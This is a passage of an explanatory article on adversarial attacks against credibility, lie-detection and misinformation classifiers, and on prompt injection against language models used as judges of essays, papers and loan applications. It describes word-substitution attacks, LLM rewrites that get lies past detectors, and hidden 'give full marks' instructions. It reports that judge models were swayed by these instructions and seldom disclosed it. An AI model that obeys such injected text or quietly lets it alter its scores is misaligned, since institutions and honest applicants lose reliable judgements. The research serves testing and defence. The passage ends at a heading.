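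The developers give no semantic score for this pair. If it is 0.85 and the filter now lets the message through, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.76. If the filter still blocks the message, the score is 0 regardless of the other two factors.

An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zeros. A score of 0.5 could mean that the attack succeeded on half the texts with almost invisible edits, or on all of them with clumsy ones, so the separate parts of the score are worth reading too.

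### Results by task and by model

The developers ran eight search programs against four target models, using about 400 texts per task. For each task, the table shows the program with the highest average BODEGA score across the target models. Any change of verdict counted as a success, even one from wrong to right.

| Task | Best program | Verdicts reversed | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
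|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 84% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 887 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 860 |

Long articles give a program many places to make a change, and they repeat their message, so altering one sentence seldom changes the overall message. Rumour threads are long too, but each post may carry its own cues, and a program has to change many of them. BLEURT may also be less reliable on the irregular language of tweets.

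The developers read 80 of the highest-scoring edits, all made by BERT-ATTACK against the smallest model. They judged that 82.5% kept the original message, as when "homes" became "houses". But they were generous with long texts. One article reported that the Syrian army had retaken east Aleppo, and the edited version had "south Aleppo" in one sentence. They accepted this as a local change, although it introduces a factual error.

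A second set of tests, closer to gaming, used only non-credible texts that the model had correctly flagged. An attack succeeded only if the model then classified the text as credible. The table gives the highest BODEGA score against each model, with queries per text in brackets. BiLSTM is a small neural network with about a million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model). The two versions of Google's language model Gemma have 2 billion and 7 billion.

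| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 (565) | 0.57 (754) | 0.57 (762) | 0.31 (2,313) |
| Propaganda | 0.66 (50) | 0.50 (100) | 0.55 (94) | 0.53 (110) |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 (123) | 0.41 (207) | 0.50 (254) | 0.52 (174) |
| Rumours | 0.62 (154) | 0.39 (174) | 0.41 (1,108) | 0.44 (202) |

The larger models were usually more accurate on unedited texts but not harder to mislead. BERT was the hardest to mislead on three of the four tasks, and on fact-checking the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. On the fourth task, news, Gemma 7B was clearly the hardest to mislead. Przybyła and colleagues do not explain the pattern. Size may not be the cause, because they trained the Gemma models differently, saving computing resources by adjusting only a small part of each model and storing its numbers less precisely.

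The Gemma models date from 2024, and current language models are far more capable, so these success rates don't carry over directly to them. Two newer studies test more recent approaches, but with broader changes than a word or two. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) had a language model change the tone of news articles while keeping the facts. All the detectors lost accuracy. Those trained on labelled articles did better overall than prompted language models, but they also lost more. Fake news was hardest to detect when it was rewritten in a neutral tone. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that its strongest rewriting attack pushed the accuracy of prompted language models below 50%, the level expected from guessing.

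### When human readers check the edits

In 2024 the BODEGA team and others organised InCrediblAE, a competition in which six teams tried to beat the existing search programs. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The organisers added a fifth task, misinformation about COVID-19, and a target model that they had retrained on adversarial examples to make it more robust.

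The teams did very well on the automatic measures. The winner, OpenFact, averaged a BODEGA score of 0.75, against 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK. The organisers then took 100 successful edits from each team, all made to fact-checking texts and targeting the retrained model, and asked people whether the meaning had been preserved. The ranking based on their answers was almost the reverse of the automatic one.

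In the table, the BODEGA score is the average over the whole competition, and the other figures are for fact-checking against the retrained model. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how often a team both reversed the verdict and kept the meaning.

| Team | Main kind of edit | BODEGA score | Verdicts reversed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
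| TextTrojaners | Words, including deletions | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Split words, look-alike characters | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Words, look-alike characters | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

An attack success rate of 100% can therefore be almost worthless if nobody reads the edited texts. Fazla and colleagues, who include members of TextTrojaners, explain that the team's attack went wrong because it used a language model to fill gaps. Such a model suggests words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Readers judged that 63% of the team's sampled edits changed the meaning and 30% were nonsense, probably because the program could also delete words.

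The human check used texts from the fact-checking task, where a single word matters most, so word edits would probably have fared better on news articles. Half the annotators were competitors, although an organiser also rated every text. Even so, three of the six teams reversed the verdict of a model that the organisers had specially hardened against attack, while keeping the meaning, in at least half of the texts.

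Look-alike characters did well because people didn't notice them. They would be useless wherever someone retypes the text, as Spanish officers did with the stories that VeriPol scored.

### Fifty queries instead of thousands

The winning programs also queried the target model many times. On the rumour task, TextTrojaners needed more than 15,000 queries per text against the retrained model, which is more than any real platform would let a user make for one post.

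*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) sets a limit of 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. Its program, TREPAT, uses a language model to rephrase a short fragment of the text, for example in a less formal style, then splits the rephrasing into separate changes. In a sentence about food prices, "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". TREPAT tries these changes one at a time, then in combination, using beam search, until the verdict changes.

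A simpler version submits each complete rephrasing unchanged. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed when BERT was the target model. The column without a limit comes from the earlier tests of BERT-ATTACK.

| Task (average length) | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, complete rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 70% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
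| Fact-checking (41 words) | 77% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours (320 words) | 44% | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news (709 words) | 96% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK went from reversing 96% of the verdicts on news to reversing none, because it uses a query on each word just to rank them, and 50 queries do not cover a 709-word article. TREPAT skips the ranking and still reversed a fair share of verdicts on short texts, which are closer in length to an application answer or a brief statement than news articles are. Complete rephrasings succeeded more often but strayed further from the original, especially for propaganda, where their average semantic score was only 0.54.

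Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with those of the best rival program, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's edit closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This shows only that TREPAT's edits were better than the rival's. For example, when editing the claim that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs, the rival changed the number to six, while TREPAT wrote "sleipnir has eight hooves!" TREPAT's version keeps the number right but would look strange in an encyclopaedia.

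TREPAT still depends on receiving a numerical score, such as "27% credible", after every query, which is unrealistic because a real user usually learns only whether the post went through. Without the number, a program cannot measure whether a change has brought the text closer to the threshold. The researchers deliberately kept this requirement so that platforms could use the tool to test their filters but attackers could not easily use it against them.

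### Words that flip many verdicts

A writer needs fewer queries, or none, if someone has already found which words work. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many attacks succeed by changing just one word, and that the same words kept turning up. For example, a classifier repeatedly filed business stories under technology when "online" was added. The researchers, most of them at MIT, defined two measures of this weakness.

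The first, κ (kappa), describes a word. It is the share of correctly classified texts whose verdict flips when the word replaces some other word in the text, at whichever position works. The second, ρ (rho), describes the whole classifier. Pair every text with every word in the vocabulary, and ρ is the share of pairs in which the word cannot flip the verdict at any position. In this invented example there are four texts and three words:

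| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "online" | Flips | Flips | Holds | Holds | 0.50 |
| "market" | Holds | Flips | Holds | Holds | 0.25 |
| "yellow" | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | 0 |

The verdict holds in nine of the twelve pairs, so ρ is 0.75. The same figure follows from the average κ, which is 0.25:

ρ = 1 − average κ

Xu and colleagues measured κ for every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, using one classifier for news topics and one for film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for the news classifier and 83.8% for the review classifier, so an average word could change the label of about 9% of the news texts and 16% of the reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about thirty, could change as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

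*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), an MIT News article, reports that in some applications 0.1% of the 30,000 words could account for almost half of all reversals. But the 49.4% in the research paper is a share of texts, not of reversals. If an average word reverses the classification of 16.2% of the reviews, then thirty words that each reverse 49.4% account for only about 0.3% of all reversals, because almost every other word can reverse some too. The classifiers' weakness is more widespread than the article suggests, though a short list of words is still enough to exploit it.

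κ also exaggerates the danger in one respect, since it counts a flip even if the new sentence is gibberish. The researchers therefore built an attack that uses only the fifty words with the highest κ and picks the most fluent and similar result. With a single changed word, it reversed 82.7% of correct verdicts on news topics and 93.5% on film reviews. Human readers agreed that the correct label still applied in 87% and 93% of the edited texts they checked. However, a review can easily remain positive after a change that would matter in a police statement, and none of the four datasets in the study was about honesty or reliability.

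A classifier's accuracy does not show whether it has this weakness. One hate-speech classifier had an accuracy of 94.5% on unedited test texts and a ρ of 71.4% on the same texts. After the researchers retrained it on single-word edits, its accuracy was almost the same, at 93.7%, but its ρ rose to 92.5%.

### Would this work for a real applicant?

Laboratory success rates shouldn't be read as forecasts of how often applicants will game a system, because a robbery victim or a borrower submits one text rather than fifty and gets back a decision rather than a score. Someone who has never used the software and makes one attempt is much weaker than any attacker in these tests.

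But the applicant doesn't have to do the searching. Estimating κ efficiently requires access to the model's internals, and Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could do it and leak the list of powerful words. Civio's VeriPol game was a crude version of such a list, and its readers needed no queries. Anyone who knows what data the model was trained on can train a substitute and query that without limit. Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion built a program that records which changes worked on a given model, and it then needed fewer queries for new texts.

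Many of the edited texts read oddly, which is the other common objection to these tests. The human ratings from InCrediblAE show that automatic similarity scores can miss this. But oddness only protects an institution if somebody reads the text. A person gaming a score can also reread each suggested edit and reject the silly ones, which the programs in these tests could not do. A real writer also doesn't have to start from a finished text and change as little as possible. The testers followed that rule to make the classifier's error unmistakable, but an applicant can have a chatbot rewrite the whole statement.

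## How a full rewrite changes a lie-detection score

Two experiments tested the effect of rewriting a whole statement to get it past a lie-detection classifier. Both used the collection of remembered and invented personal stories and kept 505 of them out of training, 243 true and 262 invented. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a language model one attempt to rewrite each invented story. Pfründer and colleagues gave people and a language model up to ten attempts and showed them the classifier's score after each one.

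### One rewrite per lie

Kleinberg and colleagues attacked two models. The stronger was FLAN-T5, a language model they had trained further on 4,542 of the stories. The other was a much simpler model that used the counts of 321 words and short phrases, regardless of their order.

On the original stories, FLAN-T5 was right 78% of the time and the word-count model 64%. Even the 78% may be too high, because the labels depend on what the writers were told to do. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy is 5.7 percentage points higher with labels of this kind than with labels a researcher can verify.

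The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite the 262 lies and left the true stories alone. They tried two prompts. In the generic one, they asked only for a version of about the same length that "may appear truthful to humans". In the other, they explained that liars avoid details somebody could check, such as a named witness or a card payment, and asked the model to add details that nobody could check. In one lie, a couple rents a log cabin in Italy. The generic rewrite described the cabin as "charming", while the other version added a forest and a moonlit lake.

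| Version of the lies | FLAN-T5: accuracy | FLAN-T5: lies caught | Word-count model: accuracy | Word-count model: lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Generic rewrite | 71% | 65% | 64% | 81% |
| Rewrite with uncheckable details | 77% | 77% | 65% | 82% |

The drop from 78% to 71% understates the effect of the generic rewrite, because nearly half the stories counted were true and had not been rewritten. FLAN-T5 missed one lie in five before the rewrite and about one in three afterwards. But the AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals overlap, so this is modest evidence of a weakness.

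Adding uncheckable details barely helped the liars, and FLAN-T5's AUC rose to 0.85. The prompt had asked for more of what liars already tend to write, which may have made the lies easier to recognise. The generic rewrite also had a disadvantage, because it cut the average lie from 275 words to 206. The true stories averaged 311 words, so this widened a gap in length that a classifier could use.

The word-count model's results changed little under either rewrite, but it was a poor lie detector, labelling 54% of the true stories as deceptive.

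Kleinberg and colleagues also recruited 981 people online to read ten stories each. Some rated how truthful each story was. Others rated only how detailed it was, because earlier research had found that people detect lies better when they judge detail alone. The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of truths and lies divided by the spread of the ratings. A value of zero means readers cannot tell the two apart.

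Readers who judged truthfulness directly could not tell the true original stories from the false ones (d = −0.07). Those who rated detail did slightly better than chance (d = 0.30). After the generic rewrite, ratings of detail no longer reliably separated truths from lies, and readers who judged truthfulness directly found the lies *more* believable than the true stories (d = −0.25). The researchers report that readers did no better than chance on the rewrite with added details either, though the effect sizes they give for that rewrite don't match the average ratings in the same table.

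### Aiming the rewrite at a particular judge

These rewrites were meant for human readers, which might explain why they affected the software so little. In a second study, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested target alignment, which means fitting the rewrite to whatever the person or program judging it relies on. They used a newer model, GPT-4o, and again allowed it one attempt per lie.

In one prompt, GPT-4o was told that human readers would be looking for detail. Another prompt, aimed at the word-count model, included the story's current score and the ten words and phrases with the most influence on that model's scores, in shortened form: "ago", "year", "event", "recent", "month ago", "memor", "day", "also", "week ago" and "last".

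A new group of 302 readers rated the stories for detail. The figures for the original lies come from the first study.

| Version of the lies | Word-count model: accuracy | Word-count model: lies caught | Readers rating detail (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Aimed at human readers | 63% | 77% | −0.04 |
| Aimed at the word-count model | 51% | 55% | 0.36 |

Each rewrite worked only on the judge it was aimed at. After the rewrite aimed at the word-count model, the model labelled 55% of the lies and 54% of the truths as deceptive, so its labels did not help distinguish them. Readers could still use detail to tell those same lies from the truths.

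Most of the ten words are about time and have no obvious connection with lying. They may partly reflect how the stories were collected, since people writing true stories had to pick an event from the past six months. GPT-4o didn't need to understand why the words mattered to exploit them. In an invented story about a mother's heart operation, it used "recent" in an odd phrase, having the narrator take comfort in "the recent expertise of the doctors".

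This is the best evidence that inside knowledge matters. Knowing a starting score and ten words that mattered to the classifier was enough to defeat it, though it had withstood two generic rewrites. VeriPol's developers published far more about their model. However, the researchers tested the aimed rewrite only on the weaker of their two classifiers, partly because the words that matter to the other, FLAN-T5, are hard to list. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a stronger model.

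Kleinberg and colleagues checked in two ways whether the second study's rewrites still said the same thing as the original stories. They used software that compares meanings, which gave an average similarity to the originals of 0.91 for rewrites aimed at readers and 0.95 for those aimed at the model. Another 244 people then rated how realistically each version followed from the short summary that the liar had worked from. On a five-point scale, the originals scored 3.89 and the rewrites 3.83 and 3.85, a negligible difference.

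However, a rewrite could change a date or leave out a person and still fit a summary of two or three sentences. Such changes could matter a great deal in a witness statement, even though they matter little in a story about a holiday.

### Ten attempts with feedback

A liar with more patience, or with access to the software, could keep trying. Pfründer and colleagues designed their experiment around this possibility. They targeted ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. They had trained it on the same collection, with each story cut to roughly its first 500 characters.

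The experiment used 262 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each of 330 people recruited online tried to reverse the verdict on one story by rewriting it. Llama 3.3, a language model Meta released in 2024, made another 330 attacks under the same instructions. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. After every attempt, the attacker saw the new verdict and the classifier's confidence in it. The attack ended when the verdict changed or after ten attempts.

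The classifier rated one story, in which the narrator takes a niece out for waffles, 84% likely to be deceptive. One participant toned it down, changing "the most delicious and tasty waffles known to man" to just waffles, and the estimate fell to 22%. Llama's first version, which had the pair "savoring the treat" and creating "lasting memories", scored 50.4%, still narrowly classified as deceptive.

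To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, 349 other people rated how well each version followed from the story's summary. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals (3.66 against 3.56 out of 5), but those written by people did worse, at 3.15. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. They also dropped people who failed attention checks and Llama rewrites that shortened the text too much, which left 223 rewrites by people and 278 by Llama.

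| Attacker | Lies made to look true | Truths made to look false |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People succeeded about half the time, both at making lies look true and at making truths look false. Llama got 145 of 160 lies past the classifier but made only 5 of 118 truths look false. For lies, Llama needed an average of 2.4 attempts to reach its best result, while people needed 4.2.

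The waffle story was an exception, since Llama was usually better than people at this task. Llama needed up to ten attempts to reach 90.6%, but 53.8% of its first attempts already made a lie look true.

### How a good AUC can hide a failed classifier

The classifier caught only 9% of the lies that Llama had rewritten, compared with 47% of those that people had rewritten. However, people's attacks appear more damaging when judged by AUC, which was 0.59 after their attacks and 0.77 after Llama's, compared with 0.86 on the full set of test stories.

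AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can stay fairly high even when every lie falls below the threshold, as in this invented example with a threshold of 0.50.

| Story | In fact | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lie | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | Lie | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | Lie | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| D | Truth | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| E | Truth | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| F | Truth | 0.06 | 0.08 |
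| G | Truth | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Before the attack, the AUC is 1 and the classifier catches all three lies. Afterwards, the lie still scores higher in nine of the twelve lie-truth pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But every lie now scores below the 0.50 threshold, so the classifier catches none. In Llama's attacks, too, the rewritten lies ended up on the truthful side of the threshold, while most of the truths scored even lower.

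Comparing 0.77 with 0.86 also understates the loss. The attackers worked only on stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence, so before the attack its AUC on those stories was 1 by definition, and it caught every lie.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch A and B but also flag the truthful D. The lower threshold might not help for long against real attackers. The attackers in the experiment stopped as soon as the verdict changed, and they would have kept going if the threshold had been lower.

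### Why Llama could not make truths look false

Pfründer and colleagues think that people have a sense of what a lie sounds like, even if they can't describe it, and that Llama does not. Their main evidence is an index based on reality monitoring, the theory that memories of real events contain more sensations, places and times than invented ones, and fewer traces of thinking. The index adds the percentages of words about perception, place, time and emotion, then subtracts the percentage of words about thinking.

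When people tried to make a lie look true, the index rose by an average of 0.81 points, and when they tried to make a truth look false, it fell by 2.96. These opposite shifts are what the theory would predict. Llama's rewrites moved the index towards "truthful" in both cases, by 2.26 and 2.57 points.

The researchers offer two reasons. First, developers train chatbots to be helpful and honest, so a model may learn to treat deception as stating false facts without learning how a liar's account sounds. Second, a classifier may treat a text as true unless it detects signs of lying. A full rewrite can remove many of these signs at once, but making a truth look false requires adding convincing ones.

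Neither explanation has much direct support. The experiment did not include a model without the honesty training for comparison. The classifier also did not generally lean towards "truthful" on the unedited test stories. Its error rates imply that it called about 56% of them deceptive, when 52% were.

A simpler possibility is that Llama's usual style happens to resemble the true stories in this collection. Sap, Horvitz and colleagues, who gathered the stories, report in *Recollection versus Imagination* that the true ones scored higher on a measure of formal, logical writing and used fewer words about thinking. Llama's rewrites raised the same kind of measure by an average of 27 points out of 100 and cut the words about thinking, while people's rewrites left the measure almost unchanged. But Llama also made the stories more cheerful and less concrete, as the invented ones tended to be. If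 style is the main reason for the asymmetry, Llama did not need any idea of how liars write, and the asymmetry could disappear with a classifier trained on other texts.

People tried to fool only one classifier, and it was closely tied to its training data. Its accuracy was 78% on stories from the collection, but 57% on hotel reviews, 51% on opinions, 56% on statements of intent and 59% on trial transcripts. These drops of 19 to 27 points are far larger than the 4.7-point drop in the review by Loconte and colleagues. The people who fooled this classifier may have understood lying, or they may have used the feedback to find its quirks.

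Pfründer and colleagues tried two other openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, before choosing Llama as the most effective. Those two models also shifted the scores of lies much more than those of truths, although the gap was smaller for Qwen. So the asymmetry isn't peculiar to Llama, but the 90.6% comes from the most effective of the three models. All three received only an instruction, without examples of real lies. A more capable model, or one that had seen such examples, might be much better at making truths look false.

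### Rewriting with no intent to deceive

Pfründer and colleagues ran a control to find out how much of Llama's success came from trying to mislead the classifier. They gave Llama the same stories and asked for a paraphrase that kept the meaning, grammar and approximate length. The prompt did not mention lies, truth or a classifier, and Llama had one attempt.

| Llama's instruction (first attempt) | Lies then labelled true | Truths then labelled false |
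|---|---|---|
| Reverse the verdict | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

More than a third of the lies passed as true after a rewrite that was not intended to disguise them. Adding an instruction to mislead raised that share by 18.4 percentage points.

Some of that 35.4% may be due to regression to the mean. When only extreme scores are selected, some are extreme partly by luck, and a second measurement tends to be closer to the middle. Every story here had a confidence of at least 80%, so some drop was likely after any change of wording. The researchers point out that this can't explain the 18.4 points, because both sets of rewrites started from the same selection.

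The true stories give an idea of how much. The researchers had selected them in the same way, yet paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence in them by an average of only 1.0 point, compared with 32.0 for the lies. Suppose that regression pulled both groups towards the middle by the same amount, r, and that paraphrasing pushed both towards "truthful" by the same amount, a. Then

lies: r + a = 32.0

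truths: r − a = 1.0

which gives r = 16.5 and a = 15.5. On these assumptions, about half the drop for lies came from the selection and half from the paraphrase itself. The share due to the paraphrase could be larger, since a truth already scored at 97% has little room to rise.

A better test would paraphrase every story, whatever its score. The generic rewrite by Kleinberg and colleagues comes close, because it covered all 262 lies, including those that FLAN-T5 had missed or was unsure about. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain why the share of lies caught fell from 80% to 65%. But the prompt asked for a text that would appear truthful, so the rewrite wasn't a neutral paraphrase.

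Paraphrasing doesn't always have so large an effect. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models paraphrase real and fake news, then tested 17 detectors. On news about COVID-19, every detector did best on the original wording, but most of the losses were small. A BERT detector's accuracy fell from 93.0% to between 87.7% and 92.2%, depending on which model paraphrased the text. On short statements by politicians, which the detectors sorted into six grades of truth, paraphrasing raised some detectors' accuracy and lowered others'. Overall accuracy can hide a shift towards rating texts as more truthful or less truthful. A likely reason for the smaller effect is that a false claim about a vaccine remains after paraphrasing, whereas a classifier for personal stories has little to go on except how the writer tells them.

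Pfründer and colleagues warn that retelling, translating or summarising a lie might also make it pass as true. That is plausible, but they tested only English paraphrases, written by a single model and similar in length to the originals. A summary leaves out detail, which could easily make a lie look more deceptive instead. Human editors, or the police officers who wrote up complaints for VeriPol in their own words, might affect the score differently.

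Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true account probably won't make it look false to a classifier like this one. But the 0.8% applies only to true stories that the classifier had already labelled truthful with high confidence. The experiment left out borderline stories and the 27% of true test stories that the classifier had wrongly labelled deceptive. Given the direction of the shift, a paraphrase might well have helped the people who wrote them, but the experiment didn't test this.

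The result also means a changed score is not evidence of cheating. An honest applicant who writes in a second language and a liar who wants to sound sincere may use the same chatbot and get much the same style. Pfründer and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell Llama's adversarial rewrites from the original stories almost perfectly, but detecting a rewrite does not show whether the story is false.

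A rewrite that improves the score can also remove useful details from the statement. Llama's attacks removed an average of 0.65 references to time per story, compared with 0.27 for attacks written by people. In the waffle story, Llama left out that the narrator collected the niece at "around 9am", a detail an investigator would want when checking an alibi.

Truthful people may face more risk from telling the story again themselves. A few months after collecting the true stories, Sap and colleagues asked some of the writers to retell them, using their own summaries as a reminder. The new versions were slightly shorter and had fewer concrete events. They also flowed more predictably, which the researchers measured by asking how much easier it is for a language model to predict a sentence when it has the earlier ones:

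flow = [log p(sentence | topic and earlier sentences) − log p(sentence | topic)] / length of sentence

Invented stories differ from freshly remembered ones in the same three ways. Retelling changed flow by about a third as much as the difference between remembered and invented stories (d = 0.17 against 0.52). In *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a larger language model and confirmed the effect of retelling, but not an earlier finding that stories also flow more smoothly if the writer has often thought or talked about the event.

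Neither study ran the retold stories through a lie classifier, so it is unknown how retelling would affect the classifier's verdict. The direction of the change is still worrying, because a robbery victim who gives a second statement months later may sound a little more like someone making up a story, just because memories change with time.

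## How language models used as scorers can be swayed

Most of the scoring models described so far learned from thousands of labelled texts. An institution without such a collection can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain words, and send it with each document to a large language model, which returns a score. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) defines a judge as a model that receives one or two texts with an instruction about what to decide, and returns a label from a small fixed set.

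### Rubric and document in one stream of text

A trained classifier's criteria are in its weights, and training sets these before any applicant writes a word. With a language model, the criteria are part of the input:

trained classifier: score = f(document)

language model: score = g(rubric followed by document)

Nothing in a police report could change VeriPol's weights. If someone had written in a report that VeriPol should treat it as true, the program would only have counted those words along with the rest.

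A language model's weights also stay the same, but the rubric is part of its input. The software joins the rubric and the document into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model produces a rating, such as "7", by predicting what comes next. Every earlier token can influence the rating, whoever wrote it. Developers train models to put an institution's instructions ahead of anything in a document, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small model, an instruction inserted into a student's answer drew attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) away from the rubric.

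Telling the model to ignore everything a document says about itself would not solve the problem, because some of those statements should affect how it applies the rubric. If a rubric rewards exact times and a witness explains that theirs are approximate because of a concussion, a sensible reader would apply that criterion more leniently. A good scorer has to do the same, without giving a high mark just because a writer asks for one.

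Hidden instructions, self-praise and changes of narrative form can all move a rating without changing the relevant facts. A loan applicant might write, "I missed two payments in March, when my hours were cut." The applicant could add an instruction, hidden from the lender's staff, that asks the program for the best rating, or add self-praise such as "I have always been a dependable person", which gives the lender nothing to check. The applicant could also give the same facts in the third person: "The borrower missed two payments in March after a cut in working hours." Only the hidden instruction is clearly an attack, because honest people also praise themselves and everyone has to choose some way of telling a story.

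### Hidden instructions in graded papers

In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published *This is an Excellent Paper*, a large test of hidden instructions. They had language models grade 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, each worth up to two points. The models graded every paper without an instruction and in six altered versions, which contained either one sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded each version ten times.

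The instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10, across three of the most capable models available, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and too little effect on GPT-5.2 to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle, but not at the end. The instructions raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and the long paragraph affected it up to six times as much as the single sentence.

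The models almost never mentioned the attempt to sway them. The three stronger ones did so in 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5, which was barely affected, mentioned it in 0.1% of trials. Models reported the long paragraph less often than the single sentence (0.6% against 2.3%), perhaps partly because the paragraph ended by asking them not to mention it. An institution that reads only the model's comments would miss nearly all the attempts, including the ones that failed.

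Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple instructions that nobody had refined by trial and error. Other studies from 2026 found much larger effects. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding an instruction to exam essays raised their scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the grading prompt had no protection, and every essay gained at least 2 points.

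In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to AI conferences, with and without a single hidden instruction. They then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows the range across three conferences for some of the newer models.

| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
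| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |

Some of the small rises may be ordinary variation, because the researchers compared each altered paper with the original rather than with a version containing a harmless extra sentence. The rises for the two Gemini models are far too large to be explained this way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was the newest model in the study, so a recent model can still be swayed.

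### Hidden instructions in loan applications

Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) present *PIBench*, a benchmark closer to lenders' own work. They tested 16 models as underwriting agents, programs that read a loan application and recommend whether to approve it. Taktile, which sells software for such decisions, produced the benchmark, and its staff wrote the cases. Taktile also has an interest in the result, because the benchmark evaluates a defence the company offers.

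The benchmark has 53 attack cases, each built around a high-risk applicant. The attacker's text might be in an uploaded document, a file name, a form field, a message to the agent or data from another system. A model passes if it reports a high risk, gives any verdict other than "approve" and reveals no private data. Another 25 cases are harmless but contain wording that might set off a false alarm, such as a building firm with "Override" in its name.

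Each model processed the cases with and without tagging. Tagging marks every part of the input that the lender did not write and tells the model to treat those parts as information, never as instructions.

| Provider | Attacks resisted without tagging | Attacks resisted with tagging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Anthropic (5 models) | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Google (6 models) | 85.3% | 95.2% |

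The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved from 72.7% to 91.8%. None of the harmless cases caused a false alarm. Most of the attacks that still worked were elaborate ones inside uploaded documents.

Some of those elaborate attacks contain no instructions. One is a forged report that gives a reassuring explanation for each warning sign in the application. Tagging can signal that a model should not follow instructions in a document, but the model still has to assess whether the document's contents are true. Lenders faced this kind of fraud long before they used language models.

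The pass mark is also generous, because a model passed even if the attack made applicants look somewhat less risky. These applicants had obvious problems, such as a very low credit score and earlier bankruptcies. Gemini 3 Flash resisted 94.5% of the attacks without tagging, yet in the peer-review study one hidden sentence raised its score for almost three-quarters of the weaker papers. Assessing a paper's quality takes more judgement than reading a credit score of 520 on a form. Scoring a personal statement for trustworthiness is probably more like assessing a paper, so lenders shouldn't assume that PIBench's pass rates apply to it.

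### Self-praise and borrowed authority

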